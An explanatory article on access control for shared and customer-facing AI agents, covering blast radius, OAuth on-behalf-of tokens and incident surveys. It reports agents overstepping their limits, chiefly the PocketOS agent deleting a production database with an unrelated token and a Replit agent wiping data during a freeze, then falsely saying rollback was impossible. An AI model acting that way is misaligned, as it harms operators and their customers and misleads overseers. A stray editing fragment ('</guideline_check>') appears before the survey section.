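# AI agents that act for teams and customers: blast radius, identity errors, access control and audit

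## From a personal agent to an organisation's agent

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out in other software. It might look up an order, send an email or change a file. In the simplest case, the agent works for one person and uses that person's accounts. During 2026 vendors began selling agents for whole teams, and an agent can also deal directly with a company's customers. These agents take instructions from many people, often while nobody is watching, so the company has to decide whose instructions they should follow and what they may access. Computer security has dealt with both questions for decades, and calls this work identity and access management.

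### What an agent consists of

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision". It describes an agent as receiving instructions, retrieving any further information they call for, and processing it. The agent may then act before returning an answer.

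The model only reads and writes text, so it can write a request for a refund but cannot issue one. The harness, the software around the model, assembles the text that the model reads (the prompt), finds requests for action in the model's output, runs them and feeds the results back, often many times in one task. It can also block a request. Tools are the operations that the harness makes available, such as "search customer records" or "refund order". Credentials are the secrets, such as passwords and keys, that make outside systems accept what the agent sends.

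The model picks the action, but whether the action succeeds depends largely on the agent's credential. The model may misinterpret a prompt that tells it to refund only damaged goods, but an agent whose credential doesn't permit refunds can't issue any, whatever the model writes.

### How other systems decide what to accept

In security engineering, a principal is anyone or anything that can hold rights and have actions taken on its behalf, such as a person, an organisation or a program. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, and authorisation determines what that principal may do. A bank that authenticates a customer correctly but lets her withdraw money from her neighbour's account has made an authorisation error.

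People authenticate with a password or a fingerprint, while programs more often use an access token, a string of characters that a server issues and the program attaches to each request. The OAuth standard governs how servers issue, protect and deliver such tokens, and OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth, adds tokens that identify whoever logged in. An access token usually comes with scopes, which are named permissions such as "read invoices".

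When an agent needs to refund an order, the harness sends the order number and a token to the payment system. The payment system checks that the token is genuine and still valid, identifies the account it represents, and looks for a scope that covers refunds. If these checks pass, it issues the refund. The payment system never receives the conversation that led to the request, and an ordinary token doesn't show whether an employee asked for the refund, the model misread a complaint, or the idea came from a stranger's email that the agent opened.

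Many credentials do not show who is using them. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post that draws on public comments on the concept paper, identity specialists Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that an API key, a fixed password for programs, works for anyone who obtains it and typically gives broad access, with no scopes to limit it. Long-lived access tokens may have scopes, but a plain one also works for anyone who presents it. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend tokens that expire quickly, have narrow scopes and work with only one recipient.

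A narrow scope is worth having, but it can restrict access less than it appears to. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the help page for agents that companies build inside ChatGPT, describes a token that lets another program start such an agent. The token's scope covers only the operations of the workspace agents interface, but the agent works with its own connections to email, documents or customer records. Anyone who holds the token can therefore start an agent that has much wider access than the token itself grants.

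A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. For example, according to OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*, the @ChatGPT assistant that answers in a company's chat channels runs through its own account, and the employee's chat account only identifies who made the request. Companies have long given service accounts to backup jobs and payroll software. A payroll job runs the same steps every month, so an administrator can list the rights it needs, but an agent's steps depend on what people ask and what it reads along the way. Booth and colleagues asked their reviewers, as an open question, how an organisation can hold an agent to the fewest rights it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment.

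### One trusted operator

OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, is a simple example of the personal arrangement. A user can install it on an ordinary computer and instruct it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or Slack. According to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agent by default inherits the privileges of the user account that installs it. It can open any file the user can, including the keys and tokens it stores for other services.

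OpenClaw's developers wrote their security rules for a single user. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which audits four programs of the OpenClaw family, quotes a policy that covers only "a personal assistant (one trusted operator)". An earlier version of OpenClaw's security guidance recommended one user per machine and one gateway for that user. The gateway is the background program that connects the chat channels to the agent and applies its rules. By default the agent runs commands on the machine without asking for approval, which the developers describe as a deliberate choice for a trusted operator.

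This is a reasonable choice if the assumption holds, because the person who asks is then also the person whose accounts the agent uses. The files usually belong to that person too, who will soon notice if some disappear. When one person fills every role, there is little room for a mistake about identity.

Even an agent with a single operator reads emails and web pages that other people wrote, and text in them can steer it. NIST raises another problem, which applies to company laptops. When an agent runs on an employee's local account, other systems identify only the employee, so the company may later be unable to prove whether the person or the agent acted.

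The assumption fails entirely once a second person can send the agent a message. IMDA warns that OpenClaw in a shared Slack channel may accept instructions from any participant without further authentication. OpenClaw's developers summarise most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." Separate chat histories for each user help privacy, as OpenClaw's earlier guidance explains, but every sender can still direct the agent to use the same permissions.

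OpenClaw's newer *Security trust model* widens the rule to allow "a single operator or a mutually trusting team" for each gateway. The security overview now lists group chats and multi-user operation as supported within that limit. People who do not trust one another still need separate gateways with separate credentials, ideally on separate machines.

"Mutually trusting" is a demanding condition here. By default, an agent that runs outside a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach) can list, read and search the sessions of every agent on the same gateway, including other users' transcripts. The developers do not consider this a flaw, because everyone on one gateway is supposed to trust everyone else. A company whose sales staff are not allowed to read the finance department's files does not meet this condition.

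### Agents built for sharing

While OpenClaw's developers were adapting a personal tool for small groups, the large vendors designed agents for groups from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 22 April, describes agents that a team builds once and then shares, in ChatGPT or in the workplace chat service Slack. The agents run on remote servers rather than on anyone's laptop, so they can keep working after staff go home. OpenAI says that in its own offices one agent pulls figures every Friday and writes the weekly report, another prepares parts of the month-end accounts, and a third answers employees' questions in Slack and files a ticket when it finds a new problem.

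A run can also start without an employee present. The owner can schedule the agent, let another program trigger it, or have it respond to every message in a Slack channel, even those that don't mention it. The agents began as a research preview and are now generally available to business and education customers.

Anthropic followed on 23 June with *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), which describes a Claude that joins a Slack channel. Everyone in the channel shares the same Claude, and one person can pick up a task where another left off. Claude can schedule work for itself and work on a project for hours or days. If an administrator switches on "ambient" behaviour, it also follows up on quiet threads without being asked. Administrators choose the tools and data for each channel and can view a log of who requested each task. Anthropic reported that its internal version created 65% of its product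 team's code. This is a vendor's figure about its own staff, but it shows how far a shared agent can go beyond answering questions to doing the work. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the product is still a public beta, and Claude uses service accounts in channels and the user's own account in one-to-one messages.

*ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* (Holt, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought ChatGPT itself to Slack and Microsoft Teams on 29 September. The same day, OpenAI unveiled personal agents called dots. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after its user leaves the chat, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). A personal agent therefore no longer has to run on its user's machine or have the user present. The Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI,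 2026), also has a section on specialist dots for organisations.

In May, IMDA had advised OpenClaw users not to leave the agent unsupervised for long, especially when it can execute commands or access accounts. The vendors, by contrast, promote their agents' ability to work unattended. They also offer a safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), actions that change something, such as sending or editing, require human approval by default. But the person who builds the agent can relax that setting, so whether anyone supervises it depends on how each company configures its agents.

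### Three forms of deployment

IMDA distinguishes between personal or developer experiments, internal company use and customer-facing deployment, and expects stronger safeguards in the riskier settings. For identity questions, it is more useful to group agents by whether one employee, a team or the company's customers can instruct them. IMDA's internal-use category covers both an employee's agent and a team's agent, but OpenClaw's original assumption fails when an agent goes from one requester to several.

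A hypothetical retailer with 50,000 customers illustrates the differences. Dana, an employee, has a personal agent that works through Dana's own accounts. The 12-person finance team shares a second agent, and a third serves customers on the retailer's website.

| | Dana's agent | Finance team's agent | Customer-facing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can instruct it | Dana | 12 employees | Any of 50,000 customers |
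| Customer records it can read | 2,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Refunds an hour | 5 | 60 | 125 |
| Who sees it work | Dana | Whoever made the request; perhaps nobody during a scheduled run | The customer in the chat |
| When it can act | While Dana works | Working hours and scheduled runs | Day and night |

The number of requesters rises most steeply when an agent starts serving customers, and their relation to the company changes as well. The retailer hired the twelve people in finance and can discipline them, but it may know nothing about a customer beyond an email address. Products for teams tend not to serve people outside the company. For example, @ChatGPT does not respond to guests in a company's Slack, and OpenAI does not support it in Slack Connect channels, which link separate organisations. Standards work is also less advanced for agents that serve the public. Booth and colleagues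 plan to begin with agents inside enterprises, where the organisation has more control over both the agents and the systems they access, and leave public-facing uses for a possible later stage.

An agent's access rights widen as it serves more people. Dana's agent can read only 4% of the customer records because that is all Dana's account can open. The finance agent has to serve any of twelve people, so it is convenient to give it access to everything that any of them might need. The mismatch between access and need is extreme when an agent serves customers. Each customer's request normally concerns one record, but the retailer has given its agent standing access to all 50,000 because any customer may make the next request.

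The finance agent handles 60 refunds an hour, or five per employee, the same pace as Dana's. The work may feel no different to the team, but all 60 refunds now pass through one agent with one set of instructions. An error in those instructions can affect every refund, no matter who asked for it.

Dana will probably notice a strange refund, having asked for it. Members of the finance team see the replies to their own requests but may never look at the output of a scheduled run. On the website, the customer is the only person certain to be present in every chat, and has little reason to report receiving too much money.

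The agent's access can also outlast the reason for granting it. When Dana leaves the company, the retailer closes Dana's account, and the personal agent should lose its access at the same time. A shared service account isn't tied to one person's employment, so all twelve members of the finance team could leave and their agent would keep its rights until somebody removed them.

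## Blast radius: how much one mistake can reach

The retailer's three agents can all make the same mistake, but the damage to the company would vary greatly depending on which agent made it. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most harm that one error or compromise can cause before somebody or something stops it.

### What the term measures

The blast radius is separate from the probability of an error. Suppose the retailer tests its customer-facing agent so thoroughly that a faulty refund rule is a tenth as likely there as in Dana's agent. If the fault would cost 600 times as much, the expected loss would still be 60 times as large.

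A list of permissions is also a poor guide to blast radius. Two agents may both have the "refund order" permission, but one that issues 125 refunds an hour can lose money much faster than one that issues five. The list overstates the danger if deleted files stay in a recycle bin for a month, and understates it if the agent finds a credential that nobody meant it to use. It also shows only what a system will accept, and as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* points out, a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without authorising everything the agent might do there.

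The harm a mistake actually caused is not a reliable measure of its blast radius. A company that deletes its only database and then finds a forgotten copy might lose just an afternoon, but it could have lost all the data in it.

Five factors determine the blast radius of an agent's mistake. Reach is the set of records, accounts and money that the agent's actions can affect. Rate is the number of actions it takes in an hour. Time to detection is the time from the first wrong action until somebody notices, and any delay in stopping the agent after that adds to the damage. Reversibility is how much of the damage the company can undo. Spread is harm in systems beyond the one where the error occurred. For example, overpaid refunds also distort a retailer's accounts and sales forecasts.

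In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by taking further actions based on it.

How the factors combine depends on the kind of error. If an agent overpays refunds, each one adds to the loss, so the total is the rate of loss multiplied by the time to detection. A deletion can remove everything the agent can reach in one action, and the time to detection then matters mainly because the means of undoing it expire. For example, the cloud hosting company Railway offers scheduled database backups, keeping daily ones for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. Somebody will notice a missing database the same day, but if an agent wrote wrong prices into the database four months ago, every remaining backup contains them.

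### A refund error of 40 euros

Suppose an employee's careless edit to the refund instructions makes all three agents add 40 euros to every refund. Dana notices after an hour. The finance team finds the error after eight hours, when it checks the day's payments. No employee monitors the website chats, so the error there continues for 24 hours, until the daily check of the accounts. Each agent's loss is 40 euros × its refunds per hour × the hours until somebody stops it.

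| | Dana's agent | Finance team's agent | Customer-facing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds an hour | 5 | 60 | 125 |
| Hours until somebody notices | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| Faulty refunds | 5 | 480 | 3,000 |
| Loss without a cap | €200 | €19,200 | €120,000 |
| Loss with a daily cap of €2,000 | €200 | €2,000 | €2,000 |

The customer-facing agent loses 600 times as much as Dana's because it works 25 times as fast and its error lasts 24 times as long. This calculation doesn't include the agent's wider access to customer records.

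The last row assumes that the payment system limits the loss. The retailer allows some payments above the order total, for return postage or goodwill, so the system doesn't reject them individually. It blocks the agent's refunds for the rest of the day once these payments add up to 2,000 euros. Fifty faulty refunds trigger the cap, which takes the finance team's agent 50 minutes and the customer-facing agent 24. Without a cap, Dana's agent would pass 2,000 euros after ten working hours, so if Dana is slow to notice, a personal agent can cost more than one that serves 50,000 customers.

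A simpler cap on total refunds would protect the retailer much less. If the average correct refund is 60 euros, the customer-facing agent should pay out 180,000 euros a day, so the daily cap must be higher, say 200,000 euros. With the fault, each refund costs 100 euros, and the agent reaches the cap after 16 hours. By then, the fault has cost the retailer 80,000 euros.

A daily cap also resets, so unless reaching it alerts someone, the retailer will lose another 2,000 euros the next day, and customers with legitimate claims will wait for their money. The payment system must enforce the cap, because the model may not follow a limit in its instructions.

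### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It lost its production database, the live one that customers relied on, on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, made a single call to Railway, which hosted the data. In nine seconds, the call deleted the database and all the backups attached to its storage volume, a kind of virtual disk.

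No attacker was involved. According to Crane's account in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live system, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, using a token from a file unrelated to the task. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), which retells Crane's post, adds that PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it carried much wider authority.

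Later accounts differ on which credential the agent found. Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), identifies a Railway token stored on the user's machine, with access to everything in the account. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that it was a key for Amazon's cloud, AWS. Crane publicly blamed Railway, and both sides had good reason to dispute the facts, so their agreement that it was a Railway token is strong evidence against the AWS version.

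Accounts of the outcome also conflict. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that Crane first said three months of reservations were gone. A month later, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the data-security vendor Cyera, still described some of the data as permanently lost. Railway, however, says it recovered the database and the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware reports that Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April. The lasting damage was therefore mostly the outage, which Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts at 30 hours. Rental firms could not access their bookings and customer records during that time.

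The blast radius was much larger than that because the token had the broadest access available, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest option led customers to create such a broad token. The rate of calls hardly mattered because one call was enough, and no monitoring team could have stepped in within nine seconds.

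The damage depended on whether the deletion could be reversed. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that used the API, the interface for software, deleted it immediately. The deletion also cascaded to the backups, which then appeared unavailable. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, even if a customer has set up none of their own.

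According to Mallett, PocketOS's agent had a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. Such a rule can make a deletion less likely, but it cannot reduce the blast radius, because it does not change what the token permits. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That list is better treated as further model output, produced on request, than as a record of what caused the deletion, although many headlines called it a confession.

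Railway has since changed the API so that deletions through it also take effect only after 48 hours, according to its changelog of 1 May 2026. Abdelwahab says the company has delayed the deletion of backups too. The 48-hour wait still applied in August, when a customer in the support thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* wanted an unneeded volume deleted immediately and Railway replied automatically that nobody could shorten the wait.

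Other agents have deleted live data in similar circumstances. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reports, even though the user, Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, and the loss would have been permanent if he had believed it. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data, according to Vanlightly in *Remediation*.

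A year later, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) described an agent running Claude Opus 5 that mistook a production database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

### Surveys and incident counts

text's source material, and I removed it.
- "Reports that" is a standard way to attribute a finding to a paper, and the user allows titles as subjects.
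</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for a report called *Agents Without Guardrails*. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an agent had acted outside its intended scope at 65% of the organisations. According to TechInformed, that figure combines the 29% of respondents who reported a measurable impact on the organisation with the 36% who reported a near miss that somebody caught before it did material harm.

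Cequence, which sponsored the survey, sells security for applications and AI agents and benefits if companies worry about them. EMA surveyed organisations in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa that have at least 1,000 employees and are deploying or evaluating agents, so small firms like PocketOS are missing. Even a random sample of this size would give the 65% a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

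Respondents could also report only what they knew about, and about 47% had no reliable inventory of their agents, so the true share may be higher than 65%. A company counts towards the 65% whether its agents exceeded their scope once or every day, so the survey can't be used to estimate the chance that any particular run will go wrong.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a similar result from an earlier survey, commissioned by Zenity, another AI security vendor. Agents exceeded their permissions at least occasionally at 53% of organisations. The two surveys suggest that out-of-scope actions are not rare, but vendors with the same commercial incentive backed both, and neither survey measures the size of the damage.

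Cyera researchers Halamish and Tokarev started from incidents instead. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, the security press and discussion threads. They cleaned and sorted the records with Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, 188 of which involved direct harm to an organisation without an outside attacker.

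Deletion of data or code was the most common kind of damage, with 65 incidents. Another 30 disrupted services or physical operations, 23 silently corrupted records or results, and 19 cost money directly. The study classified 59 more as weak access control and 22 as exposure of data or secrets. The categories total 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and the study does not explain the difference.

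Some of the cases also look doubtful. Three incidents each involve a bill of exactly $47,000 from an agent stuck in a loop, so the collection may include retellings of the same event. In the study's Sears example, 3.7 million customer records leaked from a publicly accessible database behind an AI service. That is a serious failure, but it could have happened without any mistake by the agent.

The collection is most useful as evidence that many different errors can cause harm without an attacker. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* argues that the standard lists of threats to agents assume an adversary and therefore neglect such cases.

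Halamish and Tokarev's cases are much weaker evidence of how often such incidents happen. As they acknowledge, spectacular deletions reach the press, while a company that quietly reverses an unwanted permission change has little reason to publicize it. They found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. The rise doesn't show that each agent became more dangerous, because by then more companies were using agents and more people were watching for failures. Halamish and Tokarev's employer sells a product called Agent Guardian.

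A case from October 2026, which was not an AI agent incident on the evidence so far, shows how easily a false report could enter a collection of such incidents. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated the loss of the edited second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* had reported that the production company, Mastiff, let an AI agent into its server and that the agent deleted the season. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) places the loss five weeks before the premiere, and *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) repeats the newspaper's estimate of hundreds of days of lost work. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the series again, and TV4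 moved the premiere to 2027.

### Does a company's agent have a larger radius?

The argument that a company's agents have a larger blast radius than an individual's has four premises: the company gives its agents broader rights, the agents run more often, people notice errors later, and one faulty configuration causes failures everywhere at once. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne makes the first point in TechTarget's article, saying that the radius can grow significantly once an agent has access to data, tools, identities and external systems. The counterargument is that a company can also manage caps, backups, staged rollouts and isolation centrally, while people who set up their own agents usually have none of these.

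EMA's figures support the premise about rights, at least as a description of current practice. Only 32.7% of respondents gave agents the fewest rights necessary, although 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed. When an agent acted, 34.2% checked at that moment whether it was authorised.

Personal agents can also have very broad rights. OpenClaw can do whatever its user can do, so an administrator's personal agent may have access to more than the finance team's shared one. The PocketOS token was stored on a user's own machine. Railway also offers a managed connection for AI tools that stores no token on the user's machine, issues short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the tool can access. Central administration makes it easier to limit agents to narrow permissions, but EMA's figures suggest that most large companies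 have not yet done this.

The premise about frequency is true of the retailer and matters for any error that repeats, but it has little bearing on a deletion like the one at PocketOS, where a single action did all the damage. A small deployment can also repeat an error at a high rate. One coding agent in Cyera's cases kept retrying a failed step and spent $4,200 in three hours because nothing was in place to stop it. A central spending limit could have stopped it after the first $100.

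Companies look weakest at detection. Only 32.2% of EMA's respondents said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, and 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Seven organisations most often heard of such actions first from a customer or partner. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 58% needed five hours or more to detect and respond.

For the retailer's customer-facing agent, automatic containment after 12 minutes would limit the loss to 25 faulty refunds, or 1,000 euros. After five hours, the loss would be 25,000 euros.

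Still, individuals don't always notice quickly either. In another of Cyera's cases, a user left a coding agent unattended for about 40 minutes and reported that it had deleted large parts of the computer's main drive. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers a similar allegation that 48,000 files were lost in 103 seconds. A person just sitting nearby cannot prevent a loss that fast. Compared with an individual, a company is at the greatest disadvantage with slow errors, such as overpayments, that an attentive user would have spotted the first or second time.

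Railway provides good evidence for the premise about shared configuration. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume and reported it in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. This design decision had exposed every customer who used the API, but because they all shared it, Railway could then protect them all with one change.

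A staged rollout lets a company find a shared fault before it reaches everyone. If the retailer first applied its new refund instructions to 5% of website chats, the faulty rule would cost 250 euros an hour instead of 5,000, or 6,000 euros over the full 24 hours instead of 120,000. A staged rollout helps only if somebody checks the results from the first 5% before extending the change to the rest.

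Companies have their clearest advantage in reversibility, which none of the four premises covers. A Google agent misread an instruction to clear a cache and wiped a user's drive, and recovery software could not restore any photos or videos, Tom's Hardware reports. Claude Code deleted the cloud-hosted production system of a developer named Grigorev, including 2.5 years of records and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's business support helped him restore the data within about a day, according to Tom's Hardware.

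Even a large company with every protection available can suffer a long disruption. Halamish and Tokarev cite a report that an internal coding agent at Amazon Web Services chose to delete and recreate part of a production environment, which took down a cost-analysis service for about 13 hours.

Grigorev now regularly tests whether his database backups can be restored, has turned on deletion protection, and runs any destructive command himself. A single developer can take all of these precautions, but he added them only after losing the data. A company can require them for every agent before its first run.

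## Whose authority the agent uses

Before an agent first runs, a company also has to decide whose rights it will use. The agent can use the rights of whoever makes a request, have rights of its own, or use only the rights that both it and the requester have. The choice determines what a mistaken request can reach and whose name other systems record.

### Four arrangements

U is everything the requester may do, G is what the requester or an administrator has granted to the agent, and A is the rights of the agent's own accounts. U ∩ G contains only what is in both U and G.

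Suppose Dana can read 2,000 customer records, issue refunds and change delivery addresses. Dana gives an agent permission to read customer records and issue refunds. The finance team's agent has its own accounts, which can read all 50,000 records, issue refunds and approve supplier invoices. The team lets Dana send requests to its agent.

| Arrangement | Effective rights | What Dana's request can reach | Whom the receiving system sees |
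|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | U | 2,000 records, refunds, address changes | Dana |
| Delegation | U ∩ G | 2,000 records, refunds | Dana and the agent |
| Agent identity | A | 50,000 records, refunds, supplier invoices | The agent |
| Agent identity capped by the requester | A ∩ U | 2,000 records, refunds | The agent, and Dana if the harness passes the name on |

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the standard for on-behalf-of tokens, distinguishes impersonation from delegation by what the receiving system can see. The system cannot tell an impersonating program from the person, but it can see that a delegate is a separate party acting for that person. The standard also allows a scope or time limit to restrict impersonation, so U is the most that impersonation can provide. An agent gets all of U when it works with Dana's password or in Dana's logged-in browser.

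The intersection U ∩ G is needed even though Dana can't grant rights that Dana doesn't have. A grant is usually a general scope, such as "read customer records", which doesn't list the 2,000 records Dana can open. Dana's rights may also shrink after the grant, so the overlap has to reflect both the grant and Dana's current rights.

Delegation and the capped arrangement give Dana the same result here, but they differ once Dana is gone. The agent then has no access under delegation, while under the capped arrangement it still has its own accounts and can serve the next person who asks.

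Impersonation is common. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents that operate websites through a user's browser, so the outside service cannot tell that an agent is involved. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites earlier work in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which give an agent access rights but don't identify it.

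### How an on-behalf-of token works

An on-behalf-of token shows a receiving system both the person and the agent. A program can obtain one by token exchange, in which it trades tokens it already holds for a new one. If Dana asks an agent to refund an order, the exchange runs as follows:

1. Dana logs in, and the retailer's login server issues a token that identifies Dana. The token can include a field called "may_act", which identifies the agent as a program that may act for Dana.
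2. The agent obtains a token that identifies the agent.
3. The harness sends both to the login server, Dana's as the "subject token" and the agent's as the "actor token". It also specifies the system it wants to use and the scopes it needs.
4. The server checks that both tokens are valid and that its policy allows this agent to act for Dana.
5. The server issues a new token for the payment system, with the scopes it has approved and an expiry time.
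6. The harness attaches the new token to the refund request.

If the harness sends only Dana's token, the exchange can produce impersonation but not delegation. The harness should also prove its own identity to the server. Otherwise, as Jones and colleagues warn, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for other tokens.

Decoded, the new token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "retailer-login",
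  "aud": "retailer-payments",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "danas-refund-agent" },
  "scope": "orders.read refunds.create",
  "exp": 1796378700
}
```

The subject, "sub", is Dana, and the actor, "act", is the agent. "iss" is the server that issued the token, and "aud" is the system that should accept it. "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:05 UTC on 4 December 2026, five minutes after the server issued the token. Servers typically sign such tokens, so the payment system can detect any alteration.

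The scope expresses G, but the token doesn't list Dana's rights. Either the login server must look them up before it issues the token, or the payment system must do so when the request arrives. If neither does, the effective rights are G alone, and an agent with a "read customer records" scope could open all 50,000 records on Dana's behalf. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, therefore requires the receiving system to consider the user, the agent and the rest of the token when it decides whether to allow access.

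Their draft, which a working group of the task force has since adopted under another name, puts the agent in the "client_id" field instead of "act". Auth0, a login service, uses "act" and nests inside it the application the person first logged in through. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because the existing standards do not define one. Until vendors settle on one, a company can't assume that every system receiving an on-behalf-of token will recognise the agent in it. A system that reads only "sub" will record Dana alone.

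A system that receives tokens from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, could mistake an agent for an employee if it checks only the type of the token's subject. When an agent acts for an employee, the type is "user". When the agent acts as itself, the type is "app". But Microsoft also lets a company create a user account for an agent, and there the type is "user" again. Only additional numeric codes, 11 for an agent identity and 13 for an agent's user account, distinguish the agent's account from an employee's.

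Even a token with every field correct records a decision made at one moment. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that on-behalf-of exchange establishes, when the server issues the token, whether a program may act for a user on a resource, but does not account for what the program does afterwards. Dana's token permits refunds until 10:05, whether the agent has issued one or forty. Recording who passed authority to whom also does not narrow that authority at each step, which is a separate problem for agents that hand work to other agents.

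### The accounts behind two products

Builders of OpenAI's workspace agents choose the type of account for each app the agent uses. With an "end-user account", each person who runs the agent logs in to the app, and the agent works with that person's access. The grant G consists of the app's scopes and the actions that the administrator and the builder leave available. With an "agent-owned account", everyone shares one connection, and nobody has to log in during a run.

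The name "agent-owned" can mislead, because the connected account may be the builder's own. The agent has its own identity, with rights A, if the builder connects a service account, but it impersonates the builder, no matter who is asking, if the builder connects a personal account. OpenAI recommends a service account and warns that a personal one can expose the builder's data to anyone who invokes the agent.

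Agents in Slack generally use shared or builder-configured connections because Slack cannot pause a run while each requester logs in, according to OpenAI's security overview. Under the current help page's rules, all of an agent's apps must use shared connections before it can work in Slack. So if a builder adds a Slack channel to an agent that used end-user accounts, a single shared set of rights replaces each requester's own, even though the agent's instructions haven't changed.

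The service accounts that Claude Tag uses in Slack channels and group messages are an example of agent identity. An owner of the customer's organisation sets one up in each connected system. When Claude sends a request from the isolated environment where it works, a proxy at the boundary checks the destination and attaches the credential. The model never holds the credential, so it can't reveal it. Kasselman and colleagues' draft also requires this. This protects the credential from theft but doesn't restrict what the account may do. According to Anthropic, what Claude can do with the channel's access never depends on who asked.

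In one-to-one messages, Claude works as the user and can reach only the repositories connected to the user's account, but GitHub still shows the Claude app as the author of its pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). The author recorded in a log therefore isn't always the one whose rights made the action possible.

Since September 2026, Claude has been able to use people's personal connectors, the tools they have linked to their own accounts, in channels as well as in direct messages. Before then, it could use them only in direct messages. A commentator's notes on the product, *Claude Tag*, date the change to 24 September, and Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* confirms that the feature is on for every organisation on the Team plan. Claude can use a connector only for its owner's requests, and it asks the owner first unless they have saved a standing approval. It works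 with the owner's permissions and records the work under the owner's name. Administrators have no setting that turns the feature off for the whole organisation, but they can manage the underlying connectors.

One task can now draw on two sources of authority. In the announcement's example, an employee named Priya asks Claude to compare a plan in her Google Drive with what her team has shipped. Claude reads the team's code changes through the channel's connection and the plan through Priya's. Each system still enforces its own limits, but the answer can draw on anything in A or U (the union, A ∪ U), whereas the capped arrangement allows only their overlap.

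### Hard cases

The four arrangements are easy to compare when one person makes one request. Suppose instead that three members of the finance team are directing the same task in a chat channel. Elif can read orders, issue refunds and read payroll. Marco can read orders and issue refunds. Ruth, a temporary worker, can only read orders. Elif asks the agent to pay November's overdue refunds, Marco tells it to leave out one batch, and Ruth tells it to pay October's as well.

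If the agent uses Elif's rights throughout, Ruth has caused refunds that she could not issue herself. Elif could withhold payroll access from the agent, but not refund access, because the task needs it. If the agent switches to the rights of whoever spoke last, it cannot finish the refunds Elif requested after Ruth sends her message. If it uses only the rights that all three share, it can read orders but cannot issue any refunds.

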